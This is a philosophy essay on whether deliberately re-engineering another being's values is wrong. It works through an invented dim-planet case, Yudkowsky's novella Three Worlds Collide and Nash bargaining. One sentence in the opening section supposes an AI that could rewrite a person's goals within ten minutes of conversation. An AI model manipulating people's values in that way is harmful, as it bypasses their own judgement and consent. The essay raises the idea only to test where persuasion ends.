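# Is it wrong to re-engineer another being's values?

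## What is an engineered value change?

An engineered value change is a deliberate change to what a being cares about for its own sake, made by acting on its brain, genes or program without giving it reasons. For example, a doctor engineers a change in a gambler's values by giving him a drug that makes him stop wanting to gamble. A friend who uses the gambler's bank statements to talk him out of it does not, even though the gambler may end up wanting exactly the same things. Moral philosophers disagree over whether such a change is wrong and, when it is, whether it is wrong because of the state it leads to or because of how someone brought it about.

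Nobody can yet re-engineer the values in a human brain with much precision, so most cases come from thought experiments and fiction. Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) imagines an alien civilisation that wants to end suffering by rebuilding human minds. A related real case comes from farming. Ethicists have argued since the 1980s about breeding animals with less capacity to suffer on intensive farms, according to *Introduction: Applying New Breeding Technologies to Increase Animal Welfare and the Ethical Relevance of Telos*, and one experimental strain of blind chickens did show fewer signs of stress than sighted birds in the same kind of unit. *The Blind Hens' Challenge* (2014) points out that many people find it repellent to breed such hens, yet anyone who thinks that only welfare counts seems bound to approve if welfare goes up. Breeding hens to be blind changes what they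 can perceive rather than what they want, so it falls outside the definition, but the same puzzle arises for changes to values.

The phrase "without giving it reasons" does not mark a precise boundary, because much ordinary change in what people want involves no argument. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that behaviour often comes first and the preference grows out of it. A man who takes up running to win a bet may come to love running, though nobody engineered the change. Conversation can also change values without giving reasons. *New circumstances, new values?* raises the prospect of an AI able to rewrite a person's goals in ten minutes of conversation, which would make conversation and brainwashing the same thing. Such a change would probably count as engineered if the words worked without the listener weighing them.

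Engineering also differs from manipulation. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) describes manipulation as an outside party deliberately changing someone's preferences without permission, and contrasts it with self-development, which people start for themselves through knowledge or experience. Someone who knowingly takes a pill to lose a craving has engineered her own values without being manipulated.

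### The dim-planet case

A thinking species evolved under a bright star. Its members want bright sunlight and want the ancient sun-gardens of their world to be tended. Both wants are hardwired, meaning that the aliens want these things for their own sake because of how their brains work, not because anyone taught or persuaded them. Then the star permanently dims. The gardens can survive in the weak light, but only if somebody keeps tending them.

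Each alien has 40 years left. Each of those years will score -3, where 0 is a year that is neither good nor bad for the alien living it. An engineer can rewire the aliens painlessly. A rewired alien keeps its memory and intelligence, but it wants dimness instead of sunlight and no longer cares about the gardens, which will go untended. Each of its years scores +4. Over 40 years, each alien's total is -120 without the rewiring and +160 with it, a difference of 280.

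Each year's score is based on the wants the alien has that year. Theories of wellbeing differ on whether a life with higher scores is better *for the alien*.

This example is invented and has no known published original. The closest published case is probably the Brand-New Life, from Heathwood's *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*. An eccentric billionaire offers to move you to a city that doesn't appeal to you, with friends you don't want to know and a career that bores you. You can never go back. But he also gives you a drug that gradually makes you want all of it and stop longing for your old life, and the new life will satisfy far more of your wants than the old one would have. The aliens start with negative welfare in surroundings that have already gone bad, whereas Heathwood's person starts with a decent life and the billionaire supplies both the unwelcome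 surroundings and the desire for them.

Using aliens also helps, because readers who imagine losing a spouse or a career bring their own attachment to those things. Sun-gardens matter in this case only because somebody wants them. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, uses a stranger example, a species whose overriding goal is to compute digits of pi, and remarks that some human values seem to him no less absurd.

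Six variants keep the 40 years, the -3 and the +4, and change something else:

- With consent: the engineer explains what the rewiring will do, and the alien agrees beforehand.
- In secret: the engineer rewires the aliens in their sleep, and none of them ever finds out.
- By accident: there is no engineer. A chemical seeps out of the rock and has exactly the same effect on their brains.
- Before birth: the engineer acts on embryos, so that a new generation grows up wanting dimness and never wants the sun.
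- With the environment repaired instead: the engineer puts mirrors into orbit and brings the sunlight back. The aliens keep their old wants, and their years come to +4 as well.
- With old values that harm others: the gardens take water that a neighbouring species needs to live.

### Which wants count, and which outlast themselves

Values, in the sense relevant here, are only the things a being wants for their own sake. Access to clean water is good for people because of what it leads to, as Heathwood notes, and most wants are like this. An alien may want a lamp only because it wants light. If it stops wanting the lamp when the engineer says the lamp is broken, its values have not changed. Tomasik gives the example of a boy who wants to be a paleontologist but grows up to prefer other work. On Tomasik's reading, the boy always wanted to do what would make him happy and was wrong about what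 that would be. The dim-planet rewiring, by contrast, changes what the aliens want for its own sake. They would still want it whatever they learned about the star or the gardens. Their ancestors may have evolved the want for sunlight because it kept them fed, but the aliens do not want sunlight for the sake of food.

Wants for their own sake also differ in another way, which matters more for the ethics of removing them. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) observed that some desires are "implicitly conditional on their own persistence". For example, someone who wants to go swimming when the Moon rises probably wants this only if he still feels like swimming by then. If the desire has gone by moonrise, he loses nothing by not swimming. Parfit explained that many wants are like this because people expect satisfaction from getting what they want or distress from missing it, and neither will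 follow once the want has gone.

Other wants are not conditional on our continuing to have them. Parfit imagined meeting a stranger on a train who tells him her life's ambitions. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows that they will never meet again and that his wish will soon fade. He wants her to succeed even if he has stopped caring by then. The clearest examples are wishes about what happens after one's death. People who believe that death will end them still have such wishes, which cannot be conditional on their still wanting these things when they happen, because they believe they will not exist then.

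A want like the one for a moonlit swim is a *taste*, which matters to its holder only while he has it. A *commitment* is a want that its holder wants fulfilled even if he stops having it. (These terms are not Parfit's.) To tell them apart, the holder can ask the question Parfit asked himself about saving Venice: do I want this even if I later cease to want it? In the dim-planet case, the alien's want for sunlight is a taste. If it expected to lose its craving for light, it would not mind its future self living in the dark. Its want for tended gardens is a commitment, because it wants them kept up whether or not it will still care about them.

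A taste can be stronger than a commitment. The craving for sunlight might be fierce and the loyalty to the gardens faint. The object of a want does not determine whether it is a taste or a commitment either. An alien that merely likes pruning has a taste for it, which would end if the alien stopped liking it. Many commitments do concern more than the holder's own experience, though. Tomasik, for example, wants to reduce suffering, not to feel as though he had.

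It is much less clear whether fulfilling a commitment benefits someone who no longer holds it. Parfit imagined that he had worked and paid for fifty years to save Venice, then stopped caring because of a new passion. Does he have any reason to keep paying? In *Past Desires and the Dead*, Luper attributes to Parfit the view that people have no reason to fulfil desires they no longer care about, and doubts Parfit's argument for it. Desire theorists think that a good life consists in fulfilled desires. One of them, H. E. Baber, holds that fulfilling a past commitment does add to a person's wellbeing, but a University of Oxford talk, *Past Desires and Well-being*, argues that desire theorists must reject this.

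Parfit also thought it plausible that people may ignore a desire they lost by changing their minds, because it rested on a judgement they now reject. He made an exception for changes of mind that people regard as corruption. The rewired aliens don't fit either description neatly. They may well now think the gardens worthless, but they learned nothing that led them to think so.

### Altering a being and creating one

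Altering a being affects someone who already wants things and could object, whereas when a being is created with chosen values, nobody yet has the wants that the choice will rule out. The before-birth variant doesn't fit neatly into either category. An engineer who edits an embryo that would have developed anyway is altering something, but the embryo doesn't yet have a want for sunlight that the edit could remove. Choosing which embryos to make, however, is a clear case of creation.

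Some alterations add a desire and leave the others alone. In a case of Parfit's that Heathwood discusses, an injection gives you an extremely strong desire every morning for another injection, and you have ample supplies. Other alterations replace a desire. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* quotes Dale Dorsey's example of Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long hoped to become an astronaut. She could pass the last tests and become one, or take a pill that makes her prefer to stay an earthbound pilot. Faith can have what she already wants, unlike the aliens, who cannot have their sunlight while nobody can repair the sky.

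The drug doesn't satisfy an existing want in either example. Neither does rewiring the aliens on the dim planet, since it gives them no sunlight. Tomasik shows how odd it can be to treat installing a satisfied want as if it were satisfying an old one. If you could give everyone a new preference that 2+2=4, everyone would immediately have one more satisfied preference. This would improve the world if what matters is that satisfied preferences exist, but it would do nothing for anyone if what matters is that existing beings get what they already want.

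### Outcome and process

An *outcome ground* is a reason against a change that lies in the resulting state, however that state came about. Examples are that the sun-gardens will fall into ruin, or that a universe with no sun-lovers left is poorer. A *process ground* is a reason that lies in how someone made the change, even if the result is good. For example, the engineer did not ask, hid what it was doing, or bypassed the aliens' capacity to think the matter over. Some process grounds concern the character of the one who acts. Racine, in her commentary on *Animal Disenhancement & Human Enhancement*, reports Paul Thompson's charge that the project of breeding animals to bear factory conditions displays arrogance and coldness.

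Process grounds often rest on what the altered being wants. Franklin and colleagues distinguish *meta-preferences*, which concern what preferences one has, from *preference-change preferences*, which concern how one comes to have them. An alien might be content to end up loving the dark and still object to being changed by surgery. Although one could count this frustrated want as part of the outcome, it belongs with process because it concerns how the change happens, and reaching the same final state another way would not frustrate it.

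Secrecy and lack of permission are separate grounds for objecting to how a being's values are changed. *Solutions to preference manipulation* sides with those who hold that a person can be manipulated while knowing about it and understanding how it works. An engineer who announced the rewiring and then went ahead despite everyone's protests would have acted without permission but hidden nothing.

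### Varying one thing at a time

Philosophers compare cases that differ in a single respect to find out which kind of ground is behind an objection. The simplest comparison holds the outcome fixed and varies the process. Whether the aliens are rewired with their consent, in secret or by accident, they end up with the same +160 and the same neglected gardens. If the secret rewiring seems wrong and the agreed one does not, the gardens cannot explain the difference. Nobody acts in the accidental case, so nobody can have acted badly, and any remaining regret must rest on an outcome ground.

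Richard Arneson gives an example in which he is married, devoted to philosophy and mountain biking, and is offered a pill that would replace all his desires with others that are easier to satisfy. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* adapts the example to a case where someone forces the pill on him. Arneson had also considered a friend who swallows one by accident, and thought that we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. That judgement concerns only the outcome, so it leaves open how to judge someone who slipped the pill into the friend's coffee.

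We can also keep the process the same, such as secret rewiring at night, and vary the outcome. The new lives might come to -2 a year instead of +4, or a neighbouring species might take over the gardens and look after them well. If the objection fades once the gardens are safe, it was at least partly about the gardens, but if it stays equally strong whatever the result, it is probably about the secrecy or the lack of consent.

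Some pairs of variants differ in more than one respect. Rewiring the aliens and repairing their sky both yield +160, but the repair also leaves behind sun-lovers and tended gardens, so a preference for repair could rest on either kind of ground. Factors can also interact. Perhaps consent matters a great deal when the new life is mediocre and hardly at all when the old one was agony, in which case a single comparison shows only how much consent matters in that setting. It is also hard to respond only to what a case stipulates. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* notes that, in practice, overriding consent tends to lead to worse results for the people overridden and to damage trust, so a reader told that no alien will ever find out may still half-expect that one will.

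## What happens in Three Worlds Collide, and is its bargain fair?

*Three Worlds Collide* involves three species, whereas the dim-planet case has one engineer and one species. Each of the three has values that at least one of the others finds intolerable, and the most powerful proposes to change them all, itself included. The rewiring is therefore part of a bargain, so we can ask whether its terms are fair.

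Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, published the novella in eight parts on the blog Overcoming Bias, starting with an introduction on 30 January 2009. People sometimes wrongly credit the economist Robin Hanson because it was his blog. The science-fiction novelist Peter Watts sent his readers to the story in *In Praise of Baby-Eating* (2009) while new parts were still coming out each day, and a long argument about it followed in the comments.

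### The Babyeaters and three ways to change them

A human research ship goes to investigate an exploding star and finds an alien ship there for the same reason. Both species travel by starlines, which are wormholes between stars, so either ship can follow the other home.

The human crew calls these aliens Babyeaters. *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)* explains that a Babyeater parent spawns about a hundred children, and the adults eat nearly all of them once they are old enough to talk and beg. A later part adds that a swallowed child's brain takes about a month to die. The species' ancestors kept their young in shared pens and couldn't feed them all, and the tribe punished any parent who spared its own. Honour, friendship and loyalty then evolved from the emotions that enforced the killing. The Babyeater word for "good" means "to eat children". Parents love their children, and they consider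 the act noble because it requires overcoming that love. Once they had the technology, they could have altered themselves to have one child each, but they chose not to.

The humans first wonder whether they could persuade the Babyeaters to stop, which would not be engineering. The crew's expert on alien minds, the Xenopsychologist, thinks that success might be worse than failure. The Babyeaters have no concept of forgiveness, so if they came to believe that they had done something so terrible, they would hunt one another to extinction. Later the Babyeaters send a long, carefully composed poem arguing that humans should eat their own children, partly because harsher selection would speed up human evolution. Nobody on the ship is persuaded. The Babyeaters' own desire to eat their children is hardwired. As the Xenopsychologist points out, they did it for millions of years before they had heard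 of evolution, so refuting the argument would not stop them either.

Before the poem arrives, the ship's pilot suggests altering the Babyeaters' genes so that each birth yields a single child. The Xenopsychologist objects that the offspring would grow up loathing themselves for being unable to eat babies, and that it would be kinder to kill them. The pilot's plan isn't strictly an engineered value change, because it alters the Babyeaters' bodies but not their values. It would leave them with a hardwired want that their world can no longer satisfy, as the dimming star did to the aliens of the dim planet. Her objection is based on the outcome, and it pushes the crew towards a more drastic plan. If the trouble is that the Babyeaters would still want to eat children, someone could remove that want as well.

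That is what the crew proposes next, after a third ship arrives with much better biotechnology. They would ask the newcomers to alter the brains of living Babyeater children so that they don't grow up wanting to eat their own young. They would sterilise the adults and imprison any who could not be sterilised and would not surrender. If that cost too much, they would kill most of the adults and keep enough alive in prison to preserve the culture for the children. This plan avoids the self-loathing, but it gives the adults nothing in exchange for the end of everything they care about. Akon, the ship's commander, also notices that by the same logic the newcomers could treat humans as the crew wants to treat the Babyeaters.

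### What the Superhappies offer

The newcomers call themselves the Super Happy People. They store memories in the same medium as genes and share thoughts through sex. They have rid themselves of bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic conflict, and they feel the pain of others so keenly that news of the Babyeater children incapacitates all of their crew except three, who have a tradition of acting without emotion in emergencies. Their spokeswoman, the Lady 3rd Kiritsugu, regards human suffering much as humans regard the eating of children. When Akon protests that humans chose to keep pain, she replies that this choice matters less in Superhappy values than in human ones. She adds that human children don't share the philosophies adults use to defend pain, and that a child with a broken finger only wants the pain to stop.

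The crew had said almost the same thing about the Babyeaters. Akon told her that humans wished to respect the adults' choices but could not accept what happened to the children, who had not chosen it.

She proposes to combine the three species' utility functions (their rankings of how good or bad outcomes are) until each species finds the result good enough, and to compensate every species that has to change.

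| Species | What it gives up | What it takes on | What it gets in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters | Eating children who are conscious; pain, embarrassment and romantic trouble | Children who run, scream and object but do not become self-aware until after the hunt | Two more species that eat their infants |
| Humans | Pain, embarrassment and romantic trouble | Having many more infants and eating most of them shortly before they would become conscious | Superhappies who make art that humans like, have a sense of humour and enjoy more complex pleasures; the ability to share thoughts during sex |
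| Superhappies | Their present, simpler pleasures | The same eating of infants; art, humour and more complex pleasures, provided that their total pleasure does not fall much | Neighbours who no longer suffer |

The Lady 3rd expects the Babyeaters to refuse and intends to impose the changes on them by force, but she hopes humans will be more reasonable. When the pilot refuses outright, the Xenopsychologist says quietly that she doesn't think refusal was one of the options. Akon, however, finds the proposal remarkably civilised. He points out that the Superhappies are offering humans more than humans were going to offer the Babyeaters, and suspects the Superhappies would have proposed the same terms if they had been the weaker side.

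### Two endings

Before Akon answers, the ship's engineer discovers in the Babyeaters' scientific data that any ship with a medium-sized stardrive can blow up a star. Human physicists had evidently known this and hidden it. Destroying a star destroys its starlines, so the crew could escape the bargain by blowing up the star where the three ships met. But this would cut the Superhappies off from the Babyeaters, whose children would go on dying in their parents' stomachs. Akon tells the Lady 3rd that he is inclined to accept. The Superhappies then destroy the Babyeater ship, which had turned down their proposal, and leave to prepare to invade the Babyeaters' home worlds.

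Yudkowsky wrote two endings. He told readers that the second would become the true ending only if someone suggested it in the comments before he posted the first.

In "Normal Ending", humanity goes through with the pact. A quarter of the ship's crew commit suicide when they learn the price, and Akon expects a higher proportion on Earth. Many parents kill their children too. The authorities hide this from the Superhappies, who would have tried to stop it. The Superhappy ships arrive already beautiful by human and Babyeater standards, because the Superhappies have kept their side of the bargain and changed their own tastes first. Akon pinches his arm to feel pain one last time, boards a ship and lives happily ever after.

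In "True Ending", the Confessor, an officer whose job is to guard the crew's sanity, knocks Akon out with a stun weapon. He admits that Akon was sane, but he stunned him because Akon was honest enough to keep his word. The ship flies back to the human colony of Huygens and blows up its star instead, which closes the route to Earth. The process takes three hours and forty-one minutes, too little time to evacuate even a tenth of the planet's children. About fifteen billion people die, including the crew, and the rest of humanity keeps its values. The star where the three ships met remains, so the Superhappies can still reach the Babyeaters and rescue their children. That rescue is therefore no reason to prefer one ending to the other.

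### Payment in old values and payment in new ones

To compensate the aliens for rewiring them, the engineer on the dim planet could point out that their years will be pleasant, scoring +4 instead of -3. But those scores depend on wants that the aliens don't have yet. The engineer could instead promise to plant sun-gardens on another planet and tend them for ever. An alien committed to the gardens would see some value in that promise even before being rewired, because it serves values the alien already has.

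A payment in new values is suspiciously easy to make, because an engineer who can install any want can always install one that the new circumstances satisfy. If that were enough, anybody could be compensated for anything, and no bargain over values could be unfair to the party being changed. Whether satisfying newly installed wants makes a life better is a hard question, but the value of a payment that would have satisfied the old wants doesn't depend on the answer.

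The Superhappies seem to understand this. The Lady 3rd says the art, humour and more complex pleasures would make her civilisation more valuable to humans as they are now. Someone who believes the universe is better with more art and jokes in it has a reason to welcome this part of the deal, even if she is about to become a different sort of person. In their offer, the Superhappies treat such values as commitments and try to fulfil them elsewhere in the world.

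Other parts of the offer are harder to classify. Most people already want less pain, so losing it is partly a gain by their old values, although Akon worries that people who no longer hurt when others hurt would be less the people they wanted to be. Being able to share thoughts might deepen something people already value. But no human in the story wants to eat infants, even unconscious ones, so any satisfaction humans later get from it counts as a gain only by their new values. By their old values it is a loss, which they accept to compensate the Babyeaters.

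It isn't clear that the Babyeaters get anything in return for being changed. They value the sacrifice a parent makes in killing a child it loves. Under the Superhappy plan, infants would flee and scream, but they wouldn't be conscious until they were no longer in danger of being eaten. If the Babyeaters care about the conscious child, this is like compensating the dim-planet aliens with photographs of gardens. If they care about the ritual itself, the compensation may be real and even generous, since two civilisations would adopt it. The only Babyeaters to hear the proposal rejected it, which suggests that the compensation was too small by their existing values.

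A commenter under *In Praise of Baby-Eating* thought the humans got a bad deal too. In the commenter's view, the Superhappies make people eat their children and like it, and offer art and jokes in return. The commenter leaves out the rescue of the Babyeater children, which the crew wants far more than jokes. Two officers were ready to start a war to save those children. But the Superhappies will rescue them whatever humans decide, so the rescue is not in exchange for anything.

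The offer also demands unequal sacrifices. All three species end up without pain, which is what the Superhappies wanted from the beginning. The Superhappies protect their central value by requiring that their total pleasure not fall significantly. Humans get no such protection, though they could have asked, for instance, to keep grief for the dead. The Superhappies add a good deal to their values and give up little that they care about deeply, whereas the Babyeaters lose what is most central to their morality.

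The same commenter asked why a species that can change itself so thoroughly doesn't simply make itself tolerate some human pain. The Lady 3rd has said that it could. If the Superhappies ever met a species that nobody could repair, they would alter their own empathy so that they no longer shared its pain, and would give themselves an urge to relieve the pain instead. So if their complaint is that human suffering hurts *them*, they could easily fix that without changing humans. That wouldn't help a human child with a broken finger, though, and the Lady 3rd objects to the child's suffering as well. But concern for children doesn't justify everything in the offer. One reader suggested leaving pain switched off by default and letting people turn it on once they were old enough to want it. That would protect the children and let adults keep what they say they value, and the Superhappies would have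 to give up only their sympathy with the adults who chose to suffer.

### What Akon's consent is worth

Akon tells the Lady 3rd that he cannot speak for all of humanity. She asks whether he is an unusual decision-maker, and when he says he isn't particularly, she concludes that his choice is good evidence of what others would choose. Her inference may be statistically sound, but predicting that people would consent is different from getting their consent. In the Normal Ending, the prediction is also wrong about many people, since a quarter of Akon's own crew would rather die.

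The Superhappies never say explicitly what they will do if humans refuse, but they have announced that they will alter the Babyeaters by force, so the crew concludes that they would force humans to change too. If people will undergo the same change whether they say yes or no, saying yes doesn't authorise it, just as a general's signature on a surrender doesn't mean that his country chose to be conquered. Akon's agreement can still affect how the change happens, because it avoids a war and makes the Superhappies well disposed towards later requests from human representatives.

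Akon also bargained badly, according to a reader in *[SEQ RERUN] Three Worlds Decide (5/8)*, a discussion thread from a later group rereading of the story. The reader thought Akon should have asked for the thought-sharing first, so that each side could understand the others before negotiating. He could also have asked the Superhappies to put whole populations into stasis while smaller groups worked out the terms, and he should have told them that many people would kill themselves. The last suggestion is the strongest, because the Superhappies would have cared about those deaths by their own values. Nobody told them, so they settled on terms without knowing about one of the largest harms.

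Some readers accused the Superhappies of treachery for firing on a ship that had never fired on anyone. The story frames such choices as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that, from the Superhappies' standpoint, the Babyeaters had betrayed first by refusing a cooperative compromise. But in a prisoner's dilemma the rules fix beforehand which move is the betrayal. Here the Superhappies drew up the compromise themselves and then treated refusing it as an attack. If anyone who sincerely proposes a compromise may do that, consent no longer matters, because nobody is free to withhold it.

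Real consent would probably have to come from individuals. Several readers proposed that members of any species should be free to adopt another species' values. People who found the Superhappy life attractive could take it up, and nobody would have to die to avoid it. This would not help the children, human or Babyeater, who suffer before they are able to choose. Whether their suffering justifies force against the adults is a separate question.

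### How power changes the terms

Akon believes the Superhappies would have made the same offer from a weaker position, and they are unusual enough that perhaps they would. But ordinary bargainers adjust their demands to what they could get without a deal, and a standard model from game theory, the *Nash bargaining solution*, shows by how much.

Suppose two sides can divide 10 units of something they both want, such as influence over the values of a merged civilisation. Each side has a fallback, which is what it will get if talks fail. A side's gain from a deal is its share minus its fallback. The Nash solution is the split that maximises the product of the two gains.

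If both fallbacks are 0, an even split gives 5 × 5 = 25. A split of 6 and 4 gives 24, and a split of 8 and 2 gives 16, so the solution is 5 and 5. Now suppose the stronger side could take 6 units by force, leaving the weaker side with nothing. Only the remaining 4 units depend on an agreement. If the stronger side gets 8 and the weaker side 2, each gains 2, and the product is 4. At 7 and 3 the product is 1 × 3 = 3, and at 9 and 1 it is 3 × 1 = 3, so the solution becomes 8 and 2. The weaker side's values are no less important than before. Its share has fallen from 5 to 2 only because the other side could have won a war.

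In the extreme case, the stronger side could take all 10 units by force, which would leave nothing to bargain over and make any talks a courtesy. The human crew believe they are close to this situation until the engineer speaks up.

If humans can cut the Superhappies off completely by exploding the star, the Superhappies' fallback drops from 6 to 0. But using this weapon would also badly hurt the humans, so their own fallback might be -2 instead of 0. A deal is now worth 12 units more to the two sides together than no deal, and the solution gives each of them a gain of 6. Humans end up with 4 units instead of 2, and the Superhappies with 6 instead of 8. One reader of the novella proposed that the Confessor stun Akon, threaten to blow up the star where the ships had met, and demand that the Superhappies rescue the Babyeater children while leaving humanity alone. The threat works only if the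 Superhappies believe it and can't disarm the ship first, so the crew keeps the weapon secret to prevent them from disarming it.

Mathematically, the Nash solution is the only one that meets four conditions:

- It leaves nothing on the table that could make one side better off without making the other worse off.
- It treats two sides in identical positions identically.
- It doesn't change if someone removes options that the two sides would not have picked anyway.
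- It doesn't depend on the scale used to measure either side's satisfaction.

The last condition is useful when the bargainers are aliens, because nobody knows how to compare a unit of Superhappy pleasure with a unit of human pleasure. Commenters on *In Praise of Baby-Eating* ran into this difficulty when one called the Superhappies' distress at mild human suffering an overreaction. Another answered that "mild" depends on what someone is used to, since two bowls of rice a day would be a windfall to a starving man and a severe deprivation to Bill Gates. The Nash solution avoids the dispute, because doubling all the Superhappies' numbers doubles the product for every possible split and so doesn't change which split is best.

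But a rule that never compares one side's stakes with the other's cannot give extra weight to whoever has the most to lose. It also leaves out anyone who is not negotiating. The Babyeater children have far more at stake than anyone else in the story, and they get no share unless one of the negotiators happens to care about them.

The four conditions don't make the result fair either, because the rule takes each side's fallback as given, even when it depends on force, as a mugger's does. If force shouldn't count, the bargain should start from what each side would have if everyone left everyone else alone, which brings us back to 5 and 5, or perhaps to no merger. A contributor to TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling, proposes the latter, with each species living by its own values within its own borders. A reply there says this is impossible because all three species regard the others as irredeemably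 evil, which is an overstatement, since the Superhappies keep telling humans that they love them. A better objection is that the Babyeaters do to their own children, inside their own borders, what the other two species most want to prevent. Respect for borders would much more easily settle the quarrel between humans and Superhappies over adult pain.

### What happens after five bargains

The story's galaxy presumably contains more than three civilisations. The commenter under Watts's post who thought humans got a bad deal also asked how long the Superhappies could keep blending with every species they met before they stopped being super happy.

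If each encounter merges the two sides' values half and half, the original Superhappy values soon lose most of their weight. They have half of the total after the first merger, a quarter after the second, and only 1/32, or about 3 per cent, after the fifth. By then, the species they met last has half of the total weight, and the one before it has a quarter. So the procedure favours species that meet the Superhappies later, although meeting them later has nothing to do with deserving more say.

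This would happen more slowly if a merged civilisation counted as one party for each species in it, instead of as a single party. Six species would then each end up with a 1/6 share after five encounters, whatever order they met in. But a newcomer might well object to having one vote against five, particularly if those five now all want the same things.

Even a powerful civilisation loses most of its share over repeated mergers. If it keeps 80 per cent at every merger, as in the 8 and 2 split above, it has about 33 per cent left after five. A weaker species that joined at the first merger with 20 per cent has about 8 per cent left after four more.

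The arithmetic applies to values that compete for the same time or resources. Other values can combine without loss. For example, a civilisation can learn to enjoy jokes without enjoying music any less. Some values disappear completely instead of shrinking. Under the Superhappy offer, people lose all of their capacity for heartbreak at the first meeting, rather than keeping a third of it.

Compensating everyone by the values they held before each merger would not prevent the drift either. The original Superhappies can accept the first merger because it leaves them better off by their own values. But those values make up only half of the values by which the merged civilisation judges the second merger, and only 1/16 by the fifth. A series of mergers can therefore produce a result that the original Superhappies would have fought to avoid, even if each one was acceptable to the civilisation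 that agreed to it.

### Readers who preferred the pact

Many readers thought humanity should have accepted. *Survey Results* reports a May 2009 survey of readers of Less Wrong, the discussion site that grew out of Overcoming Bias. Of the 102 respondents with a view on the two endings, 68 preferred that humans blow up the star and 34 preferred cooperation with the aliens. The respondents were volunteers from the author's own audience, so the figures are weak evidence of what people in general would think. But even this fairly like-minded group split two to one, which casts doubt on the Lady 3rd's assumption that one unexceptional human can stand in for the rest.

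Nearly three-quarters of survey respondents called themselves consequentialists, meaning they judge acts by their results. Someone who looks only at results could prefer the explosion because they think a future without human values would be worse than fifteen billion deaths, without believing that the Superhappies had no right to interfere.

All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis* argues that being changed by the Superhappies would not be such a bad result, and that the "Normal Ending", in which this happens, is the better one. People usually reject a life of pure pleasure because they fear *wireheading*, a life spent doing nothing but stimulating the pleasure centres of one's own brain, as animals could do through electrodes in experiments. They also want friends, discoveries and things to make. But the Superhappies have all of these. They travelled to the exploding star out of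 curiosity, just as the humans did, and their science is better. Mill thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a pig satisfied. All The Tropes replies that the Superhappies offer humanity the life of a satisfied Archimedes, which is much harder to turn down.

This is a good argument against the view that the Superhappy life is empty. It is a weaker answer to people who object to the eating of infants, which the essay mentions and then sets aside. It also compares two finished lives, Socrates' and Archimedes', but does not address what happens to Socrates when someone turns him into Archimedes. A person might agree that the Superhappies live well and still have commitments that the change would leave unfulfilled, just as a dim-planet alien could admit that lovers of darkness live pleasantly and still care about the gardens.

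Whether the pact leads to fewer deaths than the loss of Huygens depends on how many people there are. Huygens alone has about fifteen billion inhabitants, and it is one colony among many. If humanity numbers sixty billion and a quarter of them kill themselves, as on the ship, fifteen billion people also die under the pact. If the population is larger, more die. Most of those who die under the pact would at least have chosen to, unlike the people of Huygens, but the children whose parents kill them would not.

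A reader who responded to the survey results defended the pact with an imaginary conversation with a six-year-old who hates broccoli. Asked whether he would say magic words that made broccoli taste like chocolate, the boy hesitates and finally complains that the questions are too hard. The reader's point is that refusing would be silly, and that humans who refuse the Superhappies are silly in the same way. But the boy has no wish to keep disliking broccoli, so he gives up nothing by saying the words. A parent's wish to grieve if her child dies is different, because she may want to remain someone who would grieve, even though she knows she wouldn't miss that capacity once altered.

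Another reader answered that he did not want anyone to replace his brain except by his own choice, even if the new brain was programmed to be happy about it. The first reader replied that this was hardly fair to the new brain.

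## Is the being better off once its new wants are met?

A rewired alien gets what it wants year after year. Whether this makes its life better *for it* depends on what makes a life good, and philosophers have three main families of answers. Hedonists say it is pleasant experience, and desire theorists say it is getting what one wants. Objective-list theorists name items such as understanding, accomplishment, deep relationships, freedom and beauty (Greaves and Lederman 2016, *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*). They think these are good for a person for reasons other than her wanting or enjoying them.

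A hedonist needs to know how the aliens feel, but the scores of -3 and +4 record only what they want. Tomasik notes that wanting and liking appear to be separate systems in the brain, so someone with an electrode in his head may want more stimulation without enjoying it. If craving the sun hurts and dimness feels pleasant to the rewired aliens, a hedonist will think the rewiring is good for them. She will care about the gardens only so far as the aliens feel something about them, which they no longer do after the rewiring. But she would think it just as good to give the aliens a drug that made them cheerful and left all their wants in place.

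An objective-list theorist will probably object that the rewiring ends the work of keeping the gardens alive in failing light, which is about the clearest accomplishment the planet offers. Friendship and understanding can survive the rewiring. No objective list includes basking in the sun, so this theorist might advise the engineer to remove the want for sunlight but keep the loyalty to the gardens.

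Engineered value change poses no special difficulty for either theory. Neither uses a being's own values as the standard for how well its life goes, so once we know the facts, we can work out whether the being is better off. A desire theorist does use those values, so on her view the engineer changes the life and the standard for judging it at the same time.

### One rewiring, five totals

On the *total desire view*, a life goes better the more its satisfied desires outweigh its frustrated ones, and desires that someone has created in the being count too. By this measure, each alien on the dim planet is better off by 280, because its total rises from -120 to +160.

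On a *preference-affecting view*, satisfying the wants someone already has is good for her, while giving her new satisfied wants is neutral. To apply this view, we need to split the -3 into its parts. Suppose an alien loses 5 a year from missing the sunlight and gains 2 from the gardens, which are thin but alive (-5 + 2 = -3). The split is invented, like the rest of the case. The rewiring removes both wants, and the +4 from the dimness counts for nothing, so whether the alien is better off depends entirely on how we count the old wants once they are gone.

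If both were tastes, nothing is left to frustrate once they are gone. Each year then scores 0, so the forty years total 0, which is 120 better than before.

But in the original case the want for tended gardens was a commitment, and now the gardens are in ruins. If a wholly unmet commitment lowers the alien's well-being by 5 a year, the total is -200 and the rewiring has harmed the alien by 80. The rewiring does harm only if that yearly loss is greater than 3, which is what the alien would lose each year without the rewiring.

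A total theorist might also believe that abandoned commitments count. Each year then scores +4 for the dimness and -5 for the gardens, and the total over all the years is -40. In another case, a neighbouring species might look after the gardens, so that the old commitment is still met, at +2 a year.

| What counts | Not rewired | Rewired | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view, only wants held that year | -120 | +160 | +280 |
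| Total view, abandoned commitments count too | -120 | -40 | +80 |
| Preference-affecting view, both old wants are tastes | -120 | 0 | +120 |
| Preference-affecting view, gardens are a commitment and fall to ruin | -120 | -200 | -80 |
| Preference-affecting view, gardens are a commitment and neighbours tend them | -120 | +80 | +200 |

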